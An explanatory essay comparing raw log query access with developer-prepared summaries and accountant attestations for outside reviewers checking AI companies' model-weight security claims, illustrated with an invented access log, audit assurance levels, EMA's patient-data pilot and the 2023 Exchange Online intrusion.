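# Raw log access versus developer-prepared summaries for outside reviewers of AI model-weight security

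## What a weight-access log records and the ways a reviewer can see it

A weight-access log is an AI developer's record of who or what has read, copied or changed its models' weights. Developers say that they control all access to the weights and that few people have it. An outside reviewer, such as an auditor or a government institute, can test these claims by searching the log or can rely on the developer's summary of it. People disagree about how much the reviewer needs to see, because the log could confirm or refute the claims but also describes how to reach the weights.

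### Weights and their theft

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce every output. A report on protecting weights by the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies finished weights avoids that expense and does not have to gather the data or do the research. The thief still needs enough computing power to run the model, as well as its architecture, which may be possible to work out from the structure of the weights. The report put the running cost at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Once the model is running, nobody monitors what the thief does with it, and none of the developer's restrictions apply.

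Weights are also unusually well suited to logging because they are very large files, terabytes for the biggest models, and a developer can keep them in a few places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which spreads through documents, conversations and people's memories. As RAND pointed out, most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights, so a developer can put them behind interfaces that resist copying. Reads by people should then be rare enough to account for individually.

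RAND's report also set out five security levels for weights, each matched to a more capable class of attacker, and later work builds on them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026) gives a first draft of requirements for the top level and identifies where private companies may need a government's help.

Developers' public claims about access tend to be short. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes one from October 2023, in which OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside the company and its partner Microsoft. That claim covers which companies hold the weights, but a claim about which people can read them, and with whose permission, needs more detailed evidence. The access log is the obvious place to look for it.

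### What one record holds

Security standards agree fairly closely on what a log entry should contain. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, a copy of a control from the US standards agency NIST, lists six things each record must establish: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or systems involved. CSF Tools' *03.03.02*, which reproduces the same list from another NIST publication, says the necessary details may include time stamps and source and destination addresses.

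Commercial logging services follow the same pattern with more fields. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, documents a record format that includes the requester's identity, the time in UTC, the action, the network address the request came from, the client software, any error, and the resources the request touched. The format has no general field for the requester's device, so a developer that wants this information must record it separately. The record of a read also doesn't contain the data that was read. In a sample entry from AWS, an account fetches a file called "product-info.json", and the field for the service's response is empty because it covers only actions that change something.

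Here is an invented record of the kind a developer might keep.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | eng-212 (a person's account) |
| Time | 14 May, 02:17:09 UTC |
| Object | Model A, final weights |
| Action | Read |
| Source address | 10.8.41.7 |
| Device | Company laptop LT-5520 |
| Result | Success |
| Approved request | None |

The last line goes beyond NIST's list. A real developer may well keep approvals in a separate ticketing system. A reviewer would then need both sets of records and a way to match them. The invented log stores the approval number in the record itself to keep the arithmetic simple.

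### The invented log

Suppose this developer's log records 1,048,576 reads in one quarter. Automated services, such as the servers that load a model to answer customers, made 1,044,576 of them. People made the other 4,000, or about 0.4% of the total. Of those 4,000, 3,980 had an approved request and 20 did not. One account, eng-212, made 18 of the 20.

The claim under review, that every human read had approval, is false on these figures. The records alone cannot show how serious that is, because an engineer repairing a broken server at two in the morning and a thief with the engineer's password would leave much the same entries. Somebody has to notice the 18 reads and ask about them. The twenty exceptions are one in 200 of the human reads but only about one in 52,000 of all reads, so anyone who reads the log without separating human reads from machine reads could easily miss them.

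### Seven forms of access

A reviewer can learn about such a log in at least seven ways. The table orders them by how much the reviewer sees, from only an assurance to every record.

| Form of access | Who chooses the question | Who chooses the records | Who holds the data afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | The developer, unless the reviewer dictates the wording | Nobody; no records change hands | The developer; the reviewer has only the statement |
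| Prepared summary | The developer, sometimes from a list of topics the reviewer sends | The developer | The developer; the reviewer has totals or a narrative |
| Attestation report | The developer and its accountant, within professional standards | The accountant, for its own tests | The developer, with working papers at the accountant; the reviewer has the opinion |
| Extract | Either side | The developer | The developer has the whole log; the reviewer has the selected records |
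| Supervised access | The reviewer, within agreed limits | The reviewer, from what the developer makes available | The developer; the reviewer leaves with notes or cleared results |
| Direct query access | The reviewer | The reviewer, through its own searches | The developer has the log; the reviewer has the search results |
| Full copy | The reviewer, at any later time | Nobody; the reviewer gets everything | Both |

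In a signed statement, an officer of the company asserts that every human read had approval. The reviewer cannot find the twenty exceptions from this statement, but gains a named person who has to answer for it if it is wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "assurance levels" for audits of AI companies. The lowest relies heavily on such statements, which auditors at that level take largely at face value.

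A prepared summary contains more information. The developer's staff search the log and report what they find, such as the number of reads, how many were made by people, and perhaps a line about exceptions. The reviewer can check whether the totals add up and are consistent with last quarter's, but has to work with the categories the developer picked.

For an attestation report, an independent accountant examines the developer's description of its controls, tests some of them, and issues an opinion. The SOC 2 report is the best-known example. The accountant may look at original records, but the reviewer who reads the opinion does not see them. If the accountant tests 25 of the 4,000 human reads and all 25 happen to have approval, the accountant can report honestly without mentioning eng-212.

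An extract is the first form of access that gives the reviewer original records. The developer might send 200 of the human reads, complete in every field. The records may all be genuine but unrepresentative, and the reviewer cannot tell from them what the other 3,800 look like. At their second assurance level, Brundage and colleagues would give auditors samples of a company's training and testing logs. They acknowledge that auditors at that level assume the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them. Much depends on whether the reviewer draws the 200 records at random from the whole log or the developer chooses them. Brundage and colleagues list random sampling of logs among the safeguards against selective disclosure.

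Under supervised access, the reviewer reads original records on the developer's premises or equipment, with limits on what it may copy or publish. Brundage and colleagues describe monitored company devices issued to auditors, and the "clean rooms" that companies use in mergers, where a small team studies confidential files in isolation. A reviewer in such a room could see all 18 of eng-212's unapproved reads if the records it may consult include them, but might still leave without the account's name.

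Direct query access lets the reviewer write and run its own searches on the original log. To test the claim here, the reviewer can run a one-line query counting human reads that have no approved request, grouped by account. The query returns 18 for eng-212 and 2 elsewhere. The reviewer can then check what else that account read, from which addresses and at what hours, without waiting for the developer to decide whether the question is worthwhile.

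A reviewer with a full copy can do all of this on its own machines, months later, with tools the developer has never seen. It also has to guard the copy, because an attacker could now steal the log from either the developer or the reviewer.

The table orders the forms of access by how much the reviewer sees, not by how trustworthy the result is. A careful accountant's opinion comes earlier in the table than an extract, but it may be better evidence if the extract was selected to make the developer look good. Real arrangements also mix the forms. For example, a reviewer that runs its own searches in a supervised room has both direct query access and supervised access.

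No published scale for weight-access logs seems to be generally accepted. The nearest work concerns access to the models themselves. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google. It grades an evaluator's access from black-box (sending queries and seeing only the outputs) through grey-box to white-box (seeing the weights, the internal workings and the training data). Its table of access types runs from model outputs to computing infrastructure and has no row for access logs. The grades also don't apply neatly to logs, because an evaluator with white-box access can inspect the weights without knowing who else has read them.

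### Completeness, integrity and fairness

Arguments about log access often conflate three questions: whether the log recorded everything (completeness), whether anyone has altered it since (integrity), and whether someone's account of it is fair (fairness).

A weight-access log can be incomplete. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, AWS's logging service does not record reads of stored files by default. The customer has to switch this on for each type of resource and pay extra for it, and can choose to record only the actions that write data. If a developer chose that last setting for the storage holding its weights, the log would contain no reads from that storage. Different ways of reading the same data can also need different settings, because AWS treats files in storage and blocks in a saved copy of a disk as separate types of resource. Outages can leave gaps too. The record format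 has a field to explain late or missing information, and one of the permitted reasons is that a service failed and could not log its events, which AWS calls exceptionally rare.

Integrity concerns what happens to entries after they are logged. An insider with enough privileges might delete the entries that incriminate him, or change "none" to a plausible approval number, without leaving a trace. AWS's format allows corrections, but attaches to them the reason and the identifier of the original event. Brundage and colleagues reserve tamper-evident logging across a company's infrastructure for their highest assurance level. They considered that level infeasible in January 2026, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. A simpler precaution is for the developer to publish a short fingerprint of the log, called a hash, so that anyone can detect later changes.

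Fairness concerns how the log is described to the reviewer. Even when the log is complete and unaltered, a reviewer can be misled if the person describing it leaves out exceptions or counts them under a harmless heading.

The invented log shows how hard it can be to tell these failures apart. Suppose the developer never switched on recording for the location that eng-212 read from on those 18 occasions. The log then has 1,048,558 records, including 3,982 human reads, and only 2 exceptions. If the recording had worked but someone had later deleted the 18 entries, the remaining records would be the same. A reviewer with direct query access, or even a full copy, would get the same wrong answers in both cases. Only evidence outside the surviving records, such as an earlier fingerprint or another system's log, could reveal the loss. But if the log holds all 1,048,576 records and the developer's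 summary omits the 20 exceptions, one search of the log would expose the omission.

The choice between raw access and prepared summaries mainly affects whether the reviewer gets a fair account of the log. A reviewer who searches the original log does not rely on the developer's description of it, but must still trust that the developer recorded reads of the weights and did not alter the records.

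### The dispute

Supporters of raw access argue that a developer that chooses the questions, records and wording is assessing itself, and that a reviewer has to search the original log to find exceptions the developer missed or would rather not disclose. Supporters of prepared reports respond that the log lists the people, machines and addresses that lead to the weights, that each extra reader increases the risk of a leak, and that independent professionals can vouch for sensitive records without circulating them. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", but also warn that deeper access could expose security-critical assets to leaks, theft or sabotage. Hurel and colleagues describe how this conflict affects model evaluation, where developers restrict access out of security concerns and evaluators go without the information they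 need. Others take a middle position and would let the reviewer see the records under supervision, or hope that cryptography can provide a trustworthy answer while the log stays where it is.

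## The case for direct query access

Supporters of direct query access argue that a reviewer who searches the original log can do four things that a reader of the developer's summary cannot: choose the question, follow up a surprising answer, compare the log with other records, and test the developer's claim without assuming that the developer is honest. The invented log, with its 20 unapproved human reads among 1,048,576, can serve as an example for each part of the argument.

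### Searching the invented log

A developer who writes a summary has to decide what to count. Suppose the summary accurately reports 1,048,576 reads in the quarter, 4,000 of them by people, and approval for 99.5% of the human reads. A reviewer can work out that 20 human reads had no approval, but can't tell that one account made 18 of them, which is more worrying than 20 engineers each forgetting the paperwork once. An average would also hide this pattern. If 80 people have access, the average is a quarter of an unapproved read per person.

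A reviewer with query access could run these searches instead. The first two results follow from the figures already given, and the last two assume further details.

| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Count the reads by people that have no approved request | 20 |
| Group those reads by account | eng-212 has 18; all other accounts together have 2 |
| List every read by eng-212, with its hour and source address | 61 reads: 43 approved, all in working hours; 18 unapproved, all between 1 and 4 a.m. from 10.8.41.7 |
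| List any other account that read weights from 10.8.41.7 | One, the automated account svc-backup, with 6 reads |

The last result is the unexpected one, because backup software should run on a server, but its account appears at an address that an engineer's laptop uses. A report on human access would leave out the account's six reads, which are among the 1,044,576 automated ones. The reviewer had no reason to ask about backups at the start of the quarter and probably wouldn't have included them in a list of topics for the developer.

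If the reviewer instead emailed these questions to the developer, an honest and prompt developer would send back the same four results. But each answer might take days, so the reviewer would ask fewer questions, and the developer would know what the reviewer suspected before replying. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work in environments where the company cannot observe or influence their tests, which email does not allow.

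With direct query access, the reviewer can also choose which weights to examine. Developers keep many versions of their models, including unfinished ones, internal research models and copies adapted for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. A developer could make this mistake innocently by summarising access only to its flagship model. A reviewer who can list every stored set of weights and count the reads of each is less likely to make it.

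The reviewer cannot tell from these searches whether the reads were made by a thief or by an engineer who repairs servers at night. To find out, the reviewer has to match the 18 reads with other records, such as the on-call rota, repair tickets and staff leave. If the engineer was on duty each time and a ticket describes a broken server, the developer has a problem with its approvals. If the engineer was on holiday, somebody else probably has the password. The matching works only when both sets of records show individual events with names and times, not totals such as the number of unapproved reads or days of leave. This supports giving reviewers access to more than the weight-access log, though some of the additional records are personal data about employees.

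A reviewer who can search the log directly still relies on the developer's good faith to keep it complete and unaltered.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. The levels apply to audits of a company's overall safety and security, so the logs in the table below include records of training and testing as well as access.

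| Level | Main evidence | What an auditor can detect | What an auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Company statements, some internal documents, tests of one system over a few weeks | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Direct evidence over months: log samples, decision records, interviews | Sloppiness; cherry-picked test results; basic failures of security controls | Problems in unsampled systems; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
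| AAL-3, high | Detailed logs with cryptographic provenance; authority to examine anything; monitoring over several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting; material misrepresentations | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion; tampered hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logging across the infrastructure; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

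Brundage and colleagues give the cost estimates with "very high uncertainty". They say audits at the lower two levels may find honest mistakes but are less likely to uncover intentional deception, which the upper two levels are meant to address.

An AAL-2 auditor of the invented log might draw 200 of the 4,000 human reads at random. On average, such a sample contains one of the 20 exceptions, but about 36% of the time it contains none. It would need at least two of eng-212's 18 unapproved reads before it could suggest a pattern, and the chance of that is only about 23%. A search of the whole log returns all 18, provided they are still in it.

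The evidence at AAL-3 and AAL-4 helps meet that proviso. Cryptographic provenance gives mathematical evidence of where a record came from and whether anyone has changed it, and tamper-evident logging makes later alterations detectable. Even so, Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high. They intend AAL-4 to be strong enough for a treaty, and mention US-Chinese cooperation on AI safety standards as a possible use.

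Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is available yet. Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 at least very difficult, though they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI (models within a year of the state of the art) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Reviewers could get serious log access before the upper levels are achievable. Those levels are hard because they require proving where records came from and watching an entire company continuously, and searching an existing log requires neither. A developer could allow such searches as part of an AAL-2 audit, though the reviewer would have to state plainly that the log might be incomplete or altered. If a developer refused without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse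 inference, as financial auditors already do.

### Patient-level data in drug regulation

Medicines regulators have long faced a similar choice. A company that wants to sell a drug holds records on every patient in its trials and reports what it found. The regulator can check the report or redo the analysis. In the United States, companies routinely send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) data on individual patients, and FDA statisticians can rerun the company's analysis or try a different one.

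The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has worked mainly from drug companies' own accounts of their clinical studies. According to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, companies submit aggregated summaries, or lists of patients as PDF files, which can hinder analysis and slow the evaluation. EMA (2022) noted that its committee on human medicines may request the raw data during an assessment but does not receive them systematically.

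EMA launched a pilot in 2022 to see whether having the data from the start would help. Companies volunteered structured patient-level data with their applications, and regulators analysed them. *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* gives EMA's interim results for the first five applications, up to December 2023. In a survey of participants, 83% of respondents saw added value in at least one part of the assessment. Reported benefits included insights "not apparent in summarised data" and fewer questions to companies, because regulators could answer some from the data. Participants thought statistical analysis was most valuable for complex applications and for drugs whose benefit-risk balance is contentious. Regulators in countries that were not leading an assessment also ran their own analyses and used them in their comments.

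These results are encouraging but weak evidence. The interim report measures how useful participants thought the data were, but it does not count any errors the data exposed in company reports. Participation was also voluntary, and a company with something to hide would probably not have volunteered.

The pilot has nevertheless grown. Psarelli (2025), in *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, listed ten applications and planned a final report for the end of 2025, with a follow-up a year later. EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG): 2025 report* (2026) counted thirteen by December 2025. The group's chairs called the pilot successful and linked it to the EU's new pharmaceutical legislation. According to EMA's interim report, the European Commission's proposal for that legislation would have companies systematically submit patient-level data with each initial application. Mondaq's *The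 EU Pharma Package* (2026) projects a two-year transition once the legislation is in force, so the main reforms would not take effect before 2028. Pink Sheet's *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data* gives the same year in its headline.

So a regulator that had mostly worked from summaries tried raw data and wants more of it. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, though. Drug companies have a strong reason to hand over their data because the regulator can keep their product off the market, a power that a voluntary auditor lacks. The consequences of a leak differ too, since stolen trial data would mainly harm patients' privacy, while a stolen access log might help someone reach the weights.

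### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

The second precedent is closer to weight security because it involves access logs and a real theft. In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which several sources link to the Chinese government, read email in Microsoft's Exchange Online cloud service. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, and a flaw in how the service checked those tokens let the key open essentially any Exchange Online account. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counted 22 affected organisations and over 500 individuals. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

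The State Department noticed the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because it paid for a premium licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a detailed log of mailbox access. Its security staff had written their own rules for searching this log. The rules listed every application that accessed a mailbox and compared each one's behaviour with its usual pattern. On 16 June, one rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

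Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had used stolen passwords or compromised devices. It discovered only on 26 June that they were using forged tokens. The detailed log had contained the evidence throughout. CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, later imitated most of the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in that log.

Other victims had to depend on what Microsoft told them. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft initially reported that the hackers had entered the Commerce Department's email on 21 June, but audit logs it later provided showed a first access on 6 June. Commerce asked for the internal logs behind Microsoft's findings so that it could make its own assessment, and received only portions. In Britain, the victims had no enhanced logging, and the National Cyber Security Centre had difficulty verifying Microsoft's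 claims about earlier activity. A right to search would not have solved this, because Microsoft had never collected the detailed logs for customers without the premium licence and could only record new activity.

Microsoft's public explanation was also inaccurate. On 6 September 2023 it published a blog post saying that the hackers had most likely obtained the key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft had no log or other evidence that the key was ever in such a file. It realised the error soon after publication and acknowledged it to the Board in November. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, only after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans. By then Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

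Reading the post more carefully would not have revealed the error, but a reviewer who asked to see the record of the crash dump would have learned that there was none. This is a good reason to let outsiders see the evidence behind a company's account. The Board obtained that evidence largely through interviews and written questions, with what it described as Microsoft's full cooperation.

The State Department's discovery is harder to apply to an outside review. Its staff searched records of their own mailboxes every day and knew what normal use looked like. They also could not see the whole attack. The Board found that only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, using records that no customer had. An AI developer would likewise know things about its systems that no visiting reviewer could get from a log.

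### Volume, missing context and false alarms

The same case also gives some support to three practical objections to raw access. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed the large MailItemsAccessed log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. The State Department's rules were based on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access, but they still produced false alarms.

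Size is probably the least serious of these for weight-access logs. If each of the 1,048,576 invented records takes up a kilobyte, the log is about a gigabyte and would fit on an ordinary laptop. A large developer's real log could be many times bigger, but reviewers can filter it rather than read it all. In the invented log, one filter leaves 4,000 human reads, and another reduces those to 20.

The filters work because the question is about people and approvals. If a thief used an automated service's password, the thief's reads would be among the other 1,044,576, which need no individual approval. To find them, the reviewer would have to compare each service's activity with its usual behaviour, as the State Department did.

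False alarms then become a problem. Suppose a rule catches all 18 suspicious reads by eng-212 but also wrongly flags one harmless read in every thousand. It would produce about 4 false alarms on the human reads, and most of its flags would be worth following up. On the whole log, it would produce roughly 1,050 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Someone at the developer would have to help explain each flag. A reviewer who published an unexplained flag as a finding could also seriously harm an innocent company. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors before publication, without letting them unduly influence the conclusions.

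To explain a flag, a reviewer needs knowledge that the log does not contain. An outsider cannot guess that svc-backup runs on only one server, or that a certain error code appears whenever a model restarts. The developer can provide some of this in a data dictionary, a document that defines every field and code. The European pilot suggests that such aids help but have limits. Companies submitted their trial data in a common format, which EMA found adequate for review, but EMA listed regulators' limited knowledge of the format among the weaknesses it identified. The regulators also needed more expertise in statistical programming and biostatistics. EMA found no evidence, however, that the extra work had impaired the assessments.

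Interviews can supply the rest. Brundage and colleagues include interviews with staff in several departments at AAL-2 and with all relevant personnel at AAL-3. They also expect the company to provide technical support for the auditors' tools and answer their questions promptly. This brings back some reliance on the developer, since the people explaining the log work for it. But the reviewer is still in a better position than the reader of a summary, because other records can usually confirm or contradict an explanation. If an engineer attributes the 18 reads to a faulty server, there should be tickets, a replacement part, or at least a colleague who remembers the fault.

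Time is harder to provide. An AAL-1 audit typically lasts a few weeks, which is long enough to run simple searches for unapproved human reads but probably too short to learn how hundreds of automated services normally behave. An AAL-2 audit, which lasts months, is more realistic for that, and the multiyear engagement at AAL-3 comes closest to the experience the State Department had. Direct query access is therefore much less useful to a reviewer who visits briefly once a year than to one who stays or returns often.

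Reviewers could also save time by searching some logs less deeply than others. EMA recommended simple descriptive analyses of all applications and more extensive work on selected ones. Psarelli gave complex applications and uncooperative companies as examples of cases that might get the fuller analysis. A reviewer of weight security could run the same few searches at every developer each quarter, starting with unapproved human reads grouped by account, and keep the long investigations for developers whose results look strange or who will not explain them.

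## The case for developer-prepared reports and attestations

Defenders of prepared reports think a reviewer can get the results of those searches without running them. The developer's staff, or an accountant, would search the log and report what they found, and the records would stay where they are.

### Reasons to leave the log with the developer

Even with the raw log, a reviewer needs the developer's help to interpret it. The engineer who set up the backups might know at once that a colleague had tested the software on the laptop where svc-backup appeared. A written report can present the account's six reads alongside this explanation and the ticket that supports it.

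A report can also be limited to the information needed to answer the reviewer's question. To check whether every human read was approved, the reviewer needs the number of unapproved human reads and, if there were any, an account of them. The reviewer doesn't need the source addresses of the automated reads, and leaving them out of the report means the reviewer can't leak them.

Limiting access to the log matters more as the number of reviewers grows. Suppose 40 business customers and 5 government bodies all want assurance about the same quarter. If each of them searches the log, 45 organisations will hold results about the developer's most sensitive systems. If one accounting firm examines the log and the 45 organisations read its report, only the accounting firm will hold those results.

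Developer-prepared summaries can also protect employees' privacy. A reviewer who matches the raw log with leave and rota records learns a good deal about a person who may have done nothing wrong. In a summary, the developer can write "one account" and withhold the name.

Defenders also argue that a signed statement makes an officer accountable for what it says. Depending on the country and the recipient, a knowingly false statement can lead to a fraud claim, and lying to a government body is often a crime. By contrast, a developer that gives a reviewer access to an incomplete raw log hasn't necessarily claimed that the log is complete.

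Liability gives only limited protection, though. An officer who honestly relied on a faulty search may not have broken any law, and a false statement can't lead to a lawsuit unless someone discovers it. Someone therefore still needs access to the records, even if only a court or a whistleblower.

### How a SOC 2 Type II engagement works

A SOC 2 report adds an independent accountant's opinion to the developer's own statement. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of examinations. American accountants have performed them since 2011 under the standards of their professional body, the AICPA. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, the reports give a company's customers independent assurance about its controls over their data. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on a single date, and a Type II report also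 covers whether they worked over a period.

The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the parts of a Type II report. If the hypothetical developer commissions one, its management first chooses the system and period the report will cover, and which of five categories of criteria will apply: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

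Management then writes a description of the system and its controls. The criteria are fixed, but Linford & Co's *SOC 2 Type 2 Reports* points out that each organisation picks its own controls to meet them. The invented developer might write that every human read of the weights requires an approved request. Another developer might rely on a quarterly review of who has access, and under that control eng-212's reads might break no rule.

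Management also asserts in writing that the description meets the criteria, that the controls were suitable, and that they worked throughout the period. The standard is "reasonable assurance," which is less than certainty, that the developer kept its service commitments and met its system requirements.

Next, the accountant tests the controls, perhaps by reading the approval policy, watching an engineer make a request, and comparing a sample of reads with the approvals. A random sample of 25 of the 4,000 human reads has about an 88% chance of missing all 20 exceptions. The sample would have to include more than 550 reads to have a 95% chance of catching even one. This can still be good work, because the accountant is judging whether the control generally works, and one that works 99.5% of the time might well pass. But a reviewer worried about theft cares about the exceptions, which the sample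 will probably miss.

The accountant's report describes the tests and their results and gives an opinion on management's three assertions. If one of the 25 reads had no approval, the accountant would list it as an exception and then judge whether the failure was serious enough to qualify the opinion. A report with a clean opinion can therefore still list exceptions, and someone who reads only the opinion can miss them.

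The standards restrict use of the report to the developer and to parties who know enough about the system to understand it, such as current and prospective customers, business partners and regulators. A government reviewer might well qualify, but most journalists and academics would not.

### Agreed-upon procedures and bare statements

An accountant can also come closer to what the reviewer wants through an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, carrying out specific checks and reporting the findings without giving an opinion. Under *AT Section 201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, the named users of the report are responsible for whether the procedures are sufficient, because they know their own needs best. Ho explains in *AICPA Issues Standards for Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* that the AICPA's similar standard, revised in 2019, lets an accountant report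 without first getting a written assertion that the subject meets the criteria.

A reviewer could therefore have the accountant run the same search, counting every human read with no approved request and grouping the results by account. According to Weaver's *AUP engagements offer more flexibility*, system security is an accepted subject for such work. Weaver also notes that the party engaging the accountant must agree to the procedures and acknowledge that they are appropriate. If that party is the developer, the reviewer should make sure its own questions are in the contract.

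A signed statement involves no accountant, but readers can mistake it for an accountant's report. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* describes a client whose supplier had assembled its own "SOC 2" with a system description, a list of controls and management's assertion that it met them, but no accountant's opinion.

Here is what each document could contain about the invented log.

| Document | Possible content | What a reader learns about the 20 exceptions |
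|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | "Every human read had an approved request." | Nothing. The statement is false, though the officer may not know it. |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Control: approval before every human read. Test: compare 25 reads with approvals. Result: no exceptions. | Nothing. With a luckier sample, the reader would learn that one or two reads had no approval. |
| Agreed-upon-procedures report | Procedure: count all human reads with no approved request, by account. Finding: 18 for one account and 2 elsewhere. | The number and the pattern, but not the cause. |

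The agreed-upon-procedures report is the best argument for leaving the log with the developer. The reviewer learns that the claim is false, while the engineer's name stays private and only one outside firm sees the records. But following up on an unexpected finding such as svc-backup takes longer, because each further question requires a new agreement with the accountant and probably a new fee.

### What AI developers publish now

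OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose security certifications on web pages called trust centres, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues noted in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). OpenAI's latest SOC 2 Type II report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and every category except processing integrity. Customers can read it after logging in to the company's trust portal. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the audits that apply to each product, including ChatGPT Business and ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* presents SOC 2 and several international certifications as support for customers' compliance with privacy laws.

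An outsider can conclude that an independent accountant examined OpenAI's controls over certain products for a year. This is evidence of how the company protects customers' data, and some of those controls, such as those on staff logins, may well protect the weights too. But the accountant's opinion covers the commitments that go with those services. An unreleased model is not yet a service, so the storage for its weights could be out of scope, and only someone with the full report could check. A certificate for ChatGPT Enterprise also does not show how many people can read the weights, or how many did so last quarter.

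Developers make their most important promises about weight security in their safety frameworks, which commit them to protections for their most capable models. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance extends to compliance with these frameworks. They also report that when METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them.

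Developers could commission a more suitable attestation report, the SOC for Cybersecurity examination. The US Department of Labor's comparison shows that this examination generally covers a company's whole security programme, including controls that its suppliers operate, and that the company can publish the result. But the report does not list tests and their results, so the public would have to take the opinion largely on trust. The accounting firm KPMG also expects forthcoming revisions to the SOC 2 criteria to cover AI, though they might not cover model weights.

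### The 2025 exchange over Anthropic's security standard

In 2025 Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, publicly questioned whether Anthropic was meeting ASL-3, a security standard it had set for itself. He thought executives at Google, Microsoft or Amazon, whose data centres run Anthropic's models, could extract the weights if they tried, and might have a motive to.

Anthropic replied that its ASL-3 protections covered every environment where it deployed its models, including the cloud, but that it could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant a cloud company could not extract the weights even with its executives' support. He agreed that, if so, Anthropic would be in compliance, but said he was sceptical "given just your word". He also accepted that verifiable details might help attackers.

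Jason Clinton of Anthropic then replied briefly that an update of 14 May dealt with the objection, because it had removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard was meant to stop. He added a few comments off the record. Habryka inferred that Anthropic counted cloud companies' employees as "insiders" and their executives as "sophisticated insiders". He thought this stretched the word very far, though he did not call it wholly inconsistent, and he suggested that Anthropic define the term or choose another.

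This dispute was about whom the promise covered, so searching the access log would not have settled it. A written definition from Anthropic would have been more useful, which favours prepared statements as long as the developer writes them carefully. The off-the-record comments are harder to defend because, even if they were true and reassuring, other readers could neither check them nor hold Anthropic to them.

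A SOC 2 report could leave the same question open. When a company depends on another firm's services, its management may choose the "carve-out method", which excludes that firm's controls from the examination. A developer that keeps its weights in a rented data centre could then get a clean opinion that does not cover the data centre's staff.

### Who sets the scope and who pays

The carve-out is one example of the broader objection that the developer decides what the accountant examines. Defenders can reply that the report states its scope, so a careful reader can see what is missing and ask for more. This works better for a large customer, which can take its business elsewhere, than for a voluntary reviewer, who may have to accept the scope or go without a report.

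Critics also object that an opinion on controls does not establish the specific claim about access. They are right about SOC 2, as the sample of 25 reads shows. It is better to use SOC 2 to assess the general state of the developer's security and agreed-upon procedures to test the claim itself.

The objection about payment is harder to answer. The developer chooses and pays the accountant, who presumably wants to keep the client. Many companies also reach their accountant through a vendor of compliance software, and an accountant who gets many clients from one vendor has a reason to keep that vendor happy. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* describes contracts that let a vendor impose deadlines, sit in on the accountant's discussions with the client, or change the fee.

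The profession has rules against this. The accountant must set the fee, stay independent of the client, and decline or abandon an engagement if safeguards cannot reduce a serious threat to that independence. Other accountants check that firms follow the standards. According to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), firms in its programme must be peer reviewed every three years.

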